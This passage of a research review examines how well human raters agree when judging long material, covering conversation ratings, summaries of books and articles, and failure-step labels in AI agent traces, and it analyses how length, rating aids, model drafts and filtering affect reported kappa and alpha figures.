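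Most of the yes-or-no labels had higher agreement than most of the 1-to-5 scores, including the scores that raters gave message by message. Scoring each message separately was therefore not enough to match the agreement of the yes-or-no labels. Asking a more specific question seems to have raised agreement, although training may have contributed. Before starting the yes-or-no tasks, raters practiced on three conversations with known answers and had to make very few mistakes on the last one. Checking whether a message breaks a particular clause looks more like the yes-or-no task than like scoring relevance, so these results are mildly encouraging for people who check transcripts against a specification.

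In the pilots for that study, agreement was higher when raters had fewer behaviors to watch for at once. Raters in the first pilot had to watch for four to nine, and alpha was 0.18. Finch and colleagues then divided the work into tasks with one to four behaviors each, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second pilot also had more graduate-level raters, but among those raters alone, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The pilots used only two to six dialogues, so these numbers are rough. They do suggest that raters who must keep many rules in mind may disagree even about a short conversation. If long transcripts also tend to come with long specifications, researchers who record only the number of turns will attribute the effects of both to transcript length.

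Judgments of whole conversations can reach very high agreement. In *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026), three people read the same 175 conversations and rated each one on seven criteria, including fluency, coherence across turns and how well the responses followed the user's instructions. Alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 and averaged 0.88. Each conversation had six exchanges (twelve messages), one exchange more than the longest pieces that Deriu and colleagues used.

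However, the material was unusually easy to follow. A language model had generated every conversation, and each was about a single short text, such as an email or a tweet, that the user wanted reworded. The highest alpha, 0.96, was for coherence across turns, which requires reading the whole conversation. The two lowest, 0.76 and 0.78, were for whether the labels attached to each turn correctly recorded a change of tone and its direction. Raters therefore agreed more on broad judgments than on detailed checks, the reverse of the Alexa result. Because every conversation had the same number of exchanges, the figures can't show how agreement would change in longer ones.

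### What it costs to rate a long conversation

These studies probably stop at a few dozen messages partly because annotation takes so much effort. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, eleven people talked with language models and annotated their own conversations. Each conversation had to have at least five exchanges, with no maximum. But for every exchange, the participant answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once about what the model had done and once about what the participant would have preferred. The participant then wrote an ideal reply and compared three versions of the reply in pairs, answering four questions about each pair.

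That adds up to at least 32 answers and one piece of writing per exchange, all in the same session as the conversation. Five exchanges require at least 160 answers, and fifty would require at least 1,600. Lubrano and colleagues used a language model to select relevant questions so that participants would tire less. They don't say that the workload shortened conversations, but it would have given participants a reason to end later ones early. The design also can't measure agreement between raters, because each person annotated only their own conversations.

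Finch and colleagues' timings show the same pressure in a more ordinary rating task. For a dialogue of about 30 messages, the median time was 2.8 minutes for the whole-dialogue scores, 15.2 minutes for their final set of yes-or-no labels and 19.9 minutes for the message-by-message scores. At the same pace, the yes-or-no labels for a 300-message transcript would take each rater about two and a half hours. A researcher on a fixed budget can rate short conversations in detail or long ones with a few quick scores. If researchers make this trade-off, comparisons between their studies will mix the effect of length with the effect of less detailed ratings.

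Among these studies, only Deriu and colleagues compared agreement at more than two lengths, and they published no figures for those lengths. A better test may be possible with the conversations and ratings that Finch and colleagues released, because the 100 dialogues with two raters have yes-or-no labels on every chatbot message. For the same question, an analyst could check whether the two raters agree less about the last ten messages than about the first ten. This would show whether agreement declines within a 30-message conversation, but a rater who faces 300 messages may read even the first one differently.

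## Long-form summarization studies

People who check summaries often work with far more text than people who rate conversations. To find errors, a rater may have to compare a summary of several hundred words with a scientific article or a novel, much as someone might check an agent's final report against its log. Researchers most want raters to check faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in the summary.

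Few studies of long-form summarization report agreement between raters. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that tested summarization systems on datasets whose summaries averaged at least 150 words. Only 44 had people rate long summaries. Of those, 33 used more than one rater per summary, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed. In 37 of the 44, raters judged each summary as a whole.

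### Whole summaries and single clauses

Krishna and colleagues then tested whether raters would agree more if they judged smaller pieces. They used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging a little over 200 words. Three people rated the faithfulness of each whole summary. Three people also went through it clause by clause, marking whether the source supported each one. The researchers turned the clause labels into a score for the summary:

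$$F_{\text{summ}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} F_c$$

$C$ is the set of clauses in the summary, and $F_c$ is 1 if the rater found clause $c$ supported and 0 if not. The score is the share of clauses the rater found supported. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters who scored the same summary, on a 100-point scale, so a lower number means closer scores.

| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Rated clause by clause |
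|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with systems blocked from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Krishna and colleagues conclude that clause-by-clause rating gives higher agreement, and they recommend it for long summaries. The experiment doesn't show whether agreement falls with length, because both methods covered the same summaries and sources and were meant to differ only in the size of the piece being judged.

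The whole-summary and clause ratings also differed in other ways. The whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier project, whose raters had helped create the story collection and used a scale from 1 to 100. The clause labels came from newly hired freelancers who had passed an error-spotting test. For the biomedical articles, the whole-summary raters were also different people from the clause raters. They used a scale from 0 to 5, on which a one-step difference equals 20 points on a 100-point scale. The clause raters also saw highlighted source passages that might be relevant. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a different scale or unit size could change the results.

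### What averaging does by itself

Even with the same raters and the same scale, clause-by-clause scores would probably have been closer together, because averaging many yes-or-no labels cancels out much of the disagreement. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and each rater accepts any given clause with probability 0.8 without reading it. Two such raters give the same label to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of clauses, which is exactly the chance rate, so their kappa is 0. The standard deviation of their scores is

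$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 8.9$$

Although these raters have read nothing, their scores are closer together than the scores from people who rated whole summaries, which had an average spread of 14.0. Twenty clauses is realistic, since Krishna and colleagues count two or three in a 24-word summary.

The spread would also shrink as the number of clauses grows, from 17.9 points for a summary of 5 clauses to 4.5 points for one of 80. On this measure, raters who ignore the text would appear to agree better as summaries get longer. Going from 20 clauses to 80 halves the spread, as would raising the kappa for single clauses from 0 to 0.75.

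The real raters agreed much more than chance would predict. On single clauses, Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for the stories, where all three raters gave the same label to 82% of clauses, and 0.53 for the biomedical articles, where they did so for 74%. These figures are more informative than the spread, but Krishna and colleagues give no kappa for the whole-summary ratings, so it is unclear how much of the narrower spread came from better agreement and how much from averaging.

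### Rating only part of a summary

Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues used their existing labels to simulate raters who each judged a random selection of clauses. They compared the resulting scores with the scores based on every clause using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank all the summaries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With half the clauses, tau was between 0.78 and 0.89. At 0.89, the two sets of scores would put about 19 of every 20 pairs of summaries in the same order.

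Judging half the clauses increased the spread between raters by 30–40%, close to the 41% (a factor of √2) expected from averaging half as many independent labels. On the biomedical articles, raters who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer had more widely spread scores than people who rated whole summaries. These raters were still judging single clauses, so the advantage of clause-by-clause rating depended on having enough clauses to average. Some of the extra spread arose because each simulated rater got a different selection of clauses.

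Averaging is useful for scoring a summarization system. On the biomedical articles, clause-by-clause rating reduced the uncertainty in the correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings from 0.35 to 0.15. Averaging is much less useful for finding a rare violation. If a transcript contains one violation and two perfectly attentive raters each read an independently chosen random half of the steps, each has a 50% chance of seeing it, and they will give different verdicts about half the time. Krishna and colleagues make a similar point about summaries with very few errors, although the summaries in their study contained many.

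### Choosing and helping raters

The choice of raters affected agreement more than most changes to the task did. When Krishna and colleagues tested crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, they spotted planted errors in story summaries with 62% accuracy and a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.71 on the same kind of test. Agreement could therefore be much lower in a study of long texts that used crowdworkers than in a study of short texts that used freelancers, even if length had no effect.

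Highlighting the relevant parts of the source did not help raters agree. In another test with planted errors, kappa was 0.71 without any highlighting, 0.64 when software highlighted passages in the source, and 0.63 when the researchers chose the passages by hand. Accuracy was 92% or 93% in all three conditions. Highlights sped up the first few judgments on each summary, but raters needed them less as they got to know the source. Several raters said they had to read the whole source anyway, partly because a highlighted sentence could contain a pronoun without showing who it referred to.

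### When a larger piece gets higher agreement

*SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) comes closer to comparing short and long texts. Three crowdworkers rated the coherence of 100 machine-written book summaries, each over 500 words, on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19. In an earlier study with a similar design, alpha was 0.48 when crowdworkers rated news summaries of about three sentences.

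Length may well have contributed to this large drop in agreement. A book summary in this collection contained around 30 coherence errors, and a rater giving a single score must decide how much each one matters. The raters seem to have given more weight to language than to the story, since their scores correlated more strongly with the number of language errors (−0.34) than with the number of coherence errors (−0.26). Length may not be the only cause, because a plot is also harder to judge than a news item, and the summaries came from different systems.

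Goyal and colleagues had people read book and film summaries in segments of two to four sentences and mark errors from a list of defined types. Raters judged each segment in light of everything before it, so they still had to follow the whole summary.

| What raters judged | Alpha, crowdworkers | Alpha, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book summary, from 1 to 5 | 0.19 | not measured |
| Segment, contains an error or not | 0.69 | 0.90 |
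| Sentence, contains an error or not | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Raters agreed far more even though the summaries were no shorter. Judging smaller pieces can't fully explain this, because raters agreed less on sentences than on segments, which are longer. Two raters who notice the same break in the story may blame different but neighboring sentences and still agree about the segment. Raters of agent traces may similarly blame different but neighboring steps. The crowdworkers who marked segments also had defined error types, a yes-or-no question, and individual feedback on a practice task, as did the raters with the highest agreement in Finch and colleagues' dialogue study.

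Raters agreed much less on some types of error than on others. When Goyal and colleagues compared the exact words that crowdworkers had marked, alpha was 0.69 for characters who appeared without an introduction but 0.13 for contradictions. Even the experts reached only 0.18 on contradictions. To mark a contradiction, a rater has to connect two places in the text. Length might therefore reduce agreement most for contradictions, but the study doesn't report whether agreement fell as the two places got farther apart.

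### How researchers avoid rereading whole books

Most book-length studies are designed so that raters don't have to read a book for the task, which makes them less useful for studying the effect of length than they might seem. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) explains that reading takes too long, with raters needing more than 12 hours on average to read one book. The paper describes an OpenAI system that summarizes short passages, then summarizes the summaries until it has covered the whole book.

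For the final test, Wu and colleagues paid raters to read 40 popular books from 2020, two raters per book, and to rate summaries from several models. Raters of the same book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which summaries were better. If ties were rare, chance agreement would be about 50%, which gives a kappa of around 0.6. Wu and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for short passages.

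They do report that agreement fell in the later stages of training, when raters were given machine-written summaries to read and found them less coherent. The text had to fit into a model that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so raters never had to read a whole book at once. Confusing material seems to have lowered agreement even though it was not especially long. Agent traces can be confusing too, and a study that looked only at their length would miss this.

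For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read a recent book for pleasure, so raters did not have to read one for the study. The 26 books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words. Raters checked 3,158 claims from machine-written summaries and could search the book's text. Most claims had one rater, because finding two people who had read the same new book was difficult and expensive. A second reader rated 115 of the claims, covering two books, and agreed with the first on 91.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.62.

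These books were well over ten times as long as the sources in Krishna and colleagues' study, yet the kappa is between that study's clause-level figures of 0.53 and 0.74. With only 115 claims, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.84, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate drop. The two studies also used different labels, and readers who enjoyed a novel may know it better than freelancers know a biomedical article. Still, the comparison gives no sign that agreement about single claims falls sharply when the source is a whole book.

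Kim and colleagues also checked whether raters were consistent with themselves. They found 46 claims in the first summary a person rated that had the same meaning as a claim in the last, and the person gave both claims the same label every time. If momentary lapses had caused all the disagreement between readers, about four of the 46 labels should have changed. Stable differences in how people read a claim fit this result better than lapses do. However, the raters may have remembered their earlier answers, and the 46 claims came from five randomly chosen books rather than the two with a second reader.

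For *BooookScore* (2023), Chang, Goyal and colleagues had four people mark confusing passages in summaries of 100 books, without consulting the books. Each person marked a separate set of summaries, so the researchers couldn't calculate agreement by comparing their marks. Instead, they showed marked passages to another of the four, who accepted 79.7% of them as confusing. This tests whether the marks are justified but doesn't measure how many confusing passages the first person missed, which Chang and colleagues explain would require a complete list of the errors.

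Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, reduced the amount of reading by splitting novels into pieces of 4,000 tokens, about 3,000 words, and checking each answer against the relevant piece. They argue that people who rely on their memory of a whole book can check only surface-level facts. Three graduate students provided the human labels and settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels don't show how often they first disagreed.

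### Recent figures and the missing comparison by length

Agreement varies widely in newer studies, and much of the variation seems to depend on what raters are asked. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), raters answered 30 questions about each of ten machine-written books, such as how engaging the book was and how surprising its ending was. Alpha was 0.17. The paper attributes this to the subjective questions and the books' average length of 49,000 words. But most of the questions were about five short passages sampled from each book, and there were no shorter books for comparison, so the effect of length on agreement remains a guess.

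Raters who checked facts agreed much more in *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries of novel extracts in four lengths, from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Two researchers judged whether each of 204 summaries contained made-up or mistaken content, and their agreement was 0.902 (apparently kappa). Agreement was lowest, at 0.82, for mistakes about the order of events. The task was easier than checking a summary by itself because raters saw each faulty summary beside a sound one, so once they found the error in one, they knew the other was sound. They also had no time limit.

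Unlike most of this research, the *LongNovel* collection includes the same task at four lengths. The paper reports agreement by type of error, not by length, but the two researchers' original labels could be used to compare agreement across lengths if they cover all four.

Large disagreements can also persist when raters judge single claims. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three people rated claims from summaries of long documents that mix text with tables. All three gave the same score to 69.4% to 74.8% of claims, depending on the quality they were rating. Counting scores within one point as a match raised this only to 75.4% to 80.6%, so most disagreements were by two points or more. If raters had differed only slightly in how strictly they used the scale, most gaps would have been one point, so some raters had probably found different evidence or understood the claim differently.

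Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, report agreement separately for shorter and longer sources. Crowdworkers compared one-line hotel advertisements with descriptions of the hotels and marked any errors in the advertisements. The overlap between two raters' markings, measured as an F1 score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), was 0.28 for shorter descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones. When a match also required the same type of error, the scores were 0.11 and 0.20. Agreement was low for both groups but slightly higher for the longer descriptions.

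The longer descriptions probably did not make people more accurate. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and when company experts reviewed a sample of 60 markings, they found that slightly over half were not errors. These false alarms were a bigger problem with the longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. If two workers gave up looking for the same fact, both would mark it, so a longer source could raise agreement by leading workers to the same wrong answer.

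## Agreement figures from the review of agent traces

Few studies use the same rating procedure on short and long material and publish both results. Qi and colleagues did this with TrajErrBench, the collection of labeled failures that accompanies *TRAJDEBUG*. It contains 400 failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench, averaging 29.3 steps, and 86 failed software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, averaging 119.7 steps. Three raters read each run and named its critical step. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for the customer-service runs and 0.67 for the software repairs. Hazra and colleagues found a gap in agreement of only 0.03 to 0.06 between single messages and short conversations.

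The critical step is the earliest mistake that caused the run to fail, meaning that the task would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that step and from then on. Raters had to judge this from the log, without rerunning the task. In one 49-step run, an airline customer wants to change a booking and perhaps upgrade to business class for no more than $200. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so at step 25 the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the policy requires one cabin class for the whole booking. Several payment attempts then fail, and the agent transfers the customer to a human.

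The human label for this run is step 25. But the agent also left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations at step 13, and at step 33 it proposed splitting the payment in a way the booking system doesn't allow. A rater has to notice all three mistakes and then decide which one caused the failure.

Raw agreement was 91.2% for the customer-service runs and 66.7% for the software repairs. Both figures are close to the kappas because two people choosing among dozens of steps rarely match by chance. For the repairs, the unrounded kappa of 0.674 is slightly above raw agreement. Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so one of the two figures must be slightly off.

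### Why the drop does not isolate length

The published figures probably understate the drop. Qi and colleagues started with 110 software repairs and removed 24 because no two of the three raters had named the same step. At least one of the three pairs of raters therefore agreed on each remaining run, so raw agreement could not have fallen below 33%. If the 24 removed runs count as zero agreement, raw agreement across all 110 is about 52%. Qi and colleagues mention no such removals from the customer-service set, so the gap between the two sets grows from 25 percentage points to 39, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size.

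The published figures imply that all three raters agreed on about 43 of the 110 repairs and exactly two agreed on another 43. A simple model gives similar numbers. If each rater independently had a 72% chance of naming the same "obvious" step, and raters who missed it all chose different steps, all three would be expected to agree on about 41 repairs, exactly two on 48, and none on 21. The same calculation for the customer-service runs gives each rater about a 95% chance of naming the obvious step.

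Length may partly explain why agreement fell from 95% to 72%, but the tasks also differed. In the software repairs, 40.7% of critical errors were wrong choices, such as an unsuitable way to implement a fix, compared with 22.2% in customer service. An agent may settle on an approach gradually, which makes it hard to say when it made the choice, even in a short run.

The clues raters received also differed by task. For every run, they saw the full task specification and the benchmark's account of the failure. In customer service, that account listed requirements the final database did not meet, which would often point to the few tool calls that could have changed the relevant record. For the repairs, raters saw details of the failing tests, which show what the code does wrong, but they still had to find the decision that led to it.

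Before choosing the critical step in a run, raters saw the step proposed by each of three language models. On average, 1.9 of the three proposals matched the final human label for a customer-service run, compared with 1.4 for a software repair. Raters may have agreed more on the shorter customer-service runs partly because the models more often proposed the same step. The match rates alone can't show whether raters followed the models or the models were right more often on easier runs.

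Raters also disagreed about the type of mistake, even when they chose the same critical step. They recorded whether the step conflicted with the task's instructions, with something earlier in the run, or with itself. For customer service, they agreed on this label 68.9% of the time and on the step 91.2% of the time, so in at least 22% of pairs both raters chose the same step but classified the mistake differently.

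### Marking every mistake

Before building the benchmark, Qi and colleagues ran a pilot in which three computer science undergraduates marked every mistaken step in 50 failed runs from two older collections. The runs averaged about 27 steps, slightly fewer than the customer-service runs. Raters had to cite specific evidence for each step they marked, such as an observation that the agent had contradicted. Agreement was 0.54 by Fleiss' kappa.

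Kappas of 0.54 and 0.91 on runs of similar length show how much agreement can vary for reasons other than length. The pilot raters had to judge every step instead of choosing one, and the paper doesn't mention them having model proposals to consult. The runs also came from different tasks.

The pilot also suggests that length could lower agreement even among raters who miss nothing, because a longer run gives them more mistakes to follow and more steps in which the agent might repair them. All three raters marked 381 steps as mistakes, an average of 7.6 per run, and longer runs contained more of them. Only one mistake per run was critical, and agents later repaired 62% of the other 331. A rater looking for the critical step therefore has to follow each mistake forward to see whether the agent fixed it and whether it still mattered at the end. When the pilot raters classified the 331 mistakes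 as repaired, persistent or harmless, kappa was only 0.38.

Checking whether an agent broke a clause does not require this causal judgment. An agent that deletes a protected file has broken a rule against deleting it, even if it restores the file ten steps later. Agreement on critical steps may therefore be a poor predictor of agreement on violations.

Some benchmarks don't require a single answer. MP-Bench (2026) allows several plausible steps for one failure. TRAIL (2025), by Deshpande and colleagues, attaches error types and their impact to stretches of a trace. Agreement on labels like TRAIL's depends on how many errors both raters found and how closely the stretches they marked overlapped, so it isn't comparable with a kappa for one critical step.

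### Raters who choose different events

Step agreement in *LongRCA Bench*, whose runs averaged 156 steps, was 40.3%, well below even the 52% for all of TrajErrBench's software repairs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave their raters activity summaries that contained no suggested answers.

When raters disagreed, they usually named steps that were far apart. They named different steps in 185 of the 310 pairs. The two steps were within five of each other in only 31 of those pairs (16.8%) and more than 20 apart in about 118 (64%). Most pairs that disagreed had probably settled on different events, unlike in Goyal and colleagues' study of book summaries, where raters may often have blamed neighboring sentences for the same problem. A wider margin for matching steps would therefore not remove most of the disagreement.

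Zhang, Feng and colleagues report separate figures for the calibration stage, in which the same pool of students practiced on 100 other runs:

| | Pairs | Same role | Same step | More than 20 steps apart | Median gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 296 | 53.7% | 24.7% | 46.6% | 17.5 |
| Main annotation | 310 | 66.1% | 40.3% | 38.1% | 5 |
| Main annotation, raters blamed the same role | 205 | 100% | 59.0% | 24.4% | 0 |
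| Main annotation, raters blamed different roles | 105 | 0% | 3.8% | 64.8% | 42 |

Agreement on the exact step was 16 points higher in the main annotation than in calibration, although the definition of the decisive error stayed the same. Calibration had changed only how raters moved through long logs, searched for causes and recorded evidence. Better searching may have raised agreement, which would mean that raters had disagreed earlier partly because they missed evidence. But people who practice together can also develop unwritten shared habits, and the calibration runs may have been harder.

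Under the rule for assigning blame, a decisive error belongs to the instruction if the instruction already contained it, and to the agent carrying out the instruction if that agent introduced it. Two raters can read both steps and still disagree about whether a vague instruction was already wrong. They may also disagree because one of them never traced the problem back to the instruction. In either case, they would choose different roles and steps that are far apart. Every rater wrote a reason for each label, so a researcher with access to those reasons could sort many of the disagreements by cause.

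The final labels help estimate how many role matches came from chance. If raters had blamed each role as often as it appears in those labels, two raters would have matched by chance in about 30% of runs. This assumes that the runs with two ratings had the same mix of tasks as the whole benchmark. Kappa would then be about 0.5 for the role and would stay close to 0.4 for the step, where chance matches are rare. The 26-point gap in raw agreement between role and step would shrink to about 0.1 in kappa.

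Raters typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. At 250 words a minute, a rater can read about 60,000 characters in 40 minutes, roughly half of the shortest software-repair log in the collection. Raters may have spent longer on those logs, but they probably also skimmed them and used the activity summaries to decide what to read closely.

### Shorter runs are not always easy

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earlier benchmark Who&When, which has 184 failed runs averaging about 22 steps. Three experts divided the runs equally and spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on them, or roughly 23 to 30 minutes per run. This is close to the typical time in *LongRCA Bench*, whose runs had seven times as many steps. Raters also had to leave the log and visit the same websites as an agent to find out whether information was missing or the agent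 had overlooked it.

Each of the three experts was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. Zhang, Yin and colleagues explain that several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and that judging which mistake was most serious could be subjective. These percentages measure confidence rather than agreement, which can't be calculated for the first round because only one expert labeled each run. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and afterwards checked one another's work. A mistake by a confident expert could therefore go unnoticed until that final check.

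Missing information may explain some of the uncertainty. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 184 runs and concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the log in at least 21% of them. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. In those runs, raters can't tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never saw it, and a shorter log would not help.

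Chen and colleagues built the TraceElephant benchmark from 220 failed runs with complete inputs and outputs. Three people with experience debugging agents labeled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Runs averaged 20.5 model calls for one of the three systems and 29.3 for another. Agreement on the step was slightly below the 0.67 for TrajErrBench, which uses much longer software repairs, though TrajErrBench's raters had proposals from a model and Qi and colleagues had removed the hardest cases.

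Two ambiguities make the alphas harder to interpret. The paper describes the runs as evenly distributed among the three raters, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one independent label. It also doesn't specify whether the alpha for steps gave partial credit for near misses.

The two papers define the decisive step differently. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checker's step is decisive, because the system could still have recovered until then. Zhang, Feng and colleagues define the decisive step in *LongRCA Bench* as the one that introduced the error, which would be the step where the first agent invented the fact. Raters who used different definitions in the same project could disagree whatever the length of the transcript.

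Lengths are also hard to compare. Qi and colleagues give an average of 51.6 steps for the Who&When runs from a hand-built agent system, while Chen and colleagues reconstructed an average of 28.8 model calls for the same group of runs. The original log splits the work of choosing the next speaker into several steps.

### Verdicts on a whole run

Raters agreed much more about task completion in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. Its benchmark, OS-RecoveryEval, contains computer-use runs averaging 59.7 steps. A second person independently rated 30% of the runs from three open-weight agents. Raw agreement ranged from 89.2% to 98.6%, and kappa from 0.77 to 0.88.

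Most runs failed, but that explains only part of the high agreement. The agent OpenCUA-72B completed only about 5% of its tasks. Two raters who each passed 5% of its runs at random would agree about 90% of the time. The actual raters agreed on 98.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.86.

The rating task helps explain the high agreement. Annotators had a rubric that divided each task into separate requirements, and a run counted as complete only if it met all of them. One clear failure could decide the verdict, so two raters could both fail a run after noticing different problems, as in the probability model.

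### How drafts raise agreement

Raters in *Failure as a Process* also saw a model's labels before giving their own. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels and supporting evidence for every run. Two people then independently reviewed each of the 1,184 failed runs, which averaged 42 steps, and finalized the labels. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for the cause of the decisive error.

A shared draft can raise agreement even if nobody reads more carefully. Suppose two raters working alone would name the same step in 40% of runs, and each would also match the draft in 40%. If each rater independently accepts the draft without checking it in half of the runs, both will accept it in 25%. They will agree in all of those runs and in 40% of the rest, for a total of 55%. If each accepts it in three-quarters of the runs, agreement rises to about 74%.

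Drafts can also raise agreement for a good reason, by drawing attention to an event that one rater would have missed. The instructions in both projects encouraged careful checking. Zhao and colleagues had people verify the evidence behind each draft, and Qi and colleagues required a short explanation for each chosen step. But when raters can see a draft, their agreement could come from careful checking or from deference to the draft. Researchers could test this by having some raters work without drafts, or by inserting a few wrong drafts and counting how often raters correct them.

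Zhao and colleagues' raters also marked three points in each run: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one run, the agent's attempt to enter a code repository failed silently at step 2. By step 6 the agent was committed to building a website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was at least 0.94 for all three points.

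That figure looks much better than the 0.67 for TrajErrBench's software repairs, but the two statistics treat a near miss very differently. A common version of weighted kappa squares the distance between two answers and compares the average with what random pairing would produce:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two raters}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

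Suppose the decisive step varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 12 steps. Two randomly paired answers would then have an average squared gap of 2 × 12² = 288. If the two raters always chose steps exactly four apart, with neither consistently earlier, their average squared gap would be 16. Weighted kappa would be 1 − 16/288 ≈ 0.94, even though the raters never named the same step.

Partial credit suits Zhao and colleagues' purpose of describing how failures unfold over time. It is less suitable for finding rule violations, because the step before a violation may break no rule. In half of their failed runs, the decisive error came no more than one step before the point of no return, so a rater who confused the two would often still have scored well.

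### How repeated calibration raises agreement

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports high agreement on runs averaging 92.3 steps. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, covers agents that carry out research projects from the first idea to the written report. Three experts checked 50 runs against a list of failure patterns, which has 45 entries in its final version. After each round, the team added, merged or clarified patterns. Kappa was 0.85 in the fifth round.

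By then, the list had been revised to resolve disagreements from the first four rounds. The paper's description suggests that every round used the same 50 runs, so the experts may also have remembered their earlier discussions. The kappa shows that three people could reach a shared understanding of these patterns and runs. Agreement might be lower with a new rater who had only the written definitions, or among the same experts on new runs.

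Revising the rules is still a sensible response to disagreement, but agreement measured after the revision isn't comparable with a first-round figure. TraceElephant's alphas come from labels that raters gave before discussing the runs. The equivalent figure for AutoResearchEval would be the kappa from its first round, on the original list.

Fei and colleagues also found that agreement depended on the kind of failure. Experts could settle some cases by searching the files. For example, one agent's report cited a page of company ratings as a primary source, but the log contained no attempt to open the page. Other patterns required more judgment. Another agent ran 900 simulations that confirmed a textbook result, and whether this counts as a redundant discovery depends on what the rater considers new. For this reason, Fei and colleagues treat labels about depth of thought as less certain.

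### How filtering removes disagreement

Researchers often remove the runs that are hardest to label. This makes sense when building a test for automated tools, because a tool can't be graded fairly without a clear answer. But it makes the remaining runs a poor sample for measuring human agreement, especially if long runs are more likely to be unclear.

Excluding runs can raise agreement, most visibly in TrajErrBench, where removing 24 runs raised raw agreement from about 52% to 67%. *LongRCA Bench* avoids part of this problem by reporting agreement before its experts resolved any disputes. But all 294 runs behind the main agreement figures have a final label, so none can be among the 60 that Zhang, Feng and colleagues later excluded. Including the ambiguous cases among those 60 would probably have lowered agreement.

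Studies may also exclude long runs before anyone rates them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran one agent system on 30 randomly chosen tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. They left out the remaining GAIA tasks because the system's long logs were too complex to annotate. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally. They attribute most abnormal endings to problems with the computing setup but acknowledge that the exclusions may introduce bias. If some of the excluded runs were long and confused, the published agreement figures describe the more manageable runs.

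### The figures side by side

The table lists the main figures in order of average length. The figure from Zhang, Yin and colleagues is the share of labels their experts were unsure of, not a measure of agreement.

| Source and task | Average length | What raters judged | Result | Aids and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, web research and software repair | 20.5 and 29.3 model calls for two of three systems | Component; decisive step | Alpha 0.72; 0.64 | Complete inputs and outputs; labels from before discussion |
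| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, general assistant tasks | 22 steps | Agent and decisive step | 15–30% of labels uncertain | Left out many long logs |
| Qi and colleagues, pilot on mixed tasks | 27 steps | Every step, mistaken or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.54 | Raters had to cite evidence |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29.3 steps | Critical step | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | Three model proposals; failure details |
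| Zhao and colleagues, command-line tasks | 42 steps | Cause; three points in time | Kappa 0.83; weighted kappa at least 0.94 | Model draft with evidence; no timed-out runs |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, computer use | 59.7 steps | Whole task completed or not | Kappa 0.77–0.88 | Detailed rubric |
| Fei and colleagues, research projects | 92.3 steps | Presence of failure patterns | Kappa 0.85 | Fifth round, after revisions to the list |
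| Qi and colleagues, software repair | 119.7 steps | Critical step | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 | Three model proposals; failure details; 24 of 110 runs removed |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, five kinds of task | 156 steps | Role; decisive step | Raw agreement 66.1%; 40.3% | Factual summaries; calibration on other runs |

The longest runs have the lowest agreement on a single step, but the rest of the table shows no steady decline. Between 20 and 30 steps, the figures range from 0.54 to 0.91. At 92 steps, experts reached 0.85 with a list they had revised together. A line fitted through these rows would mostly reflect differences in the questions asked, the statistics used and the help raters received.

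The table also can't show whether agreement falls because raters overlook more or because they have more defensible answers to choose from. Either could explain the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench*.

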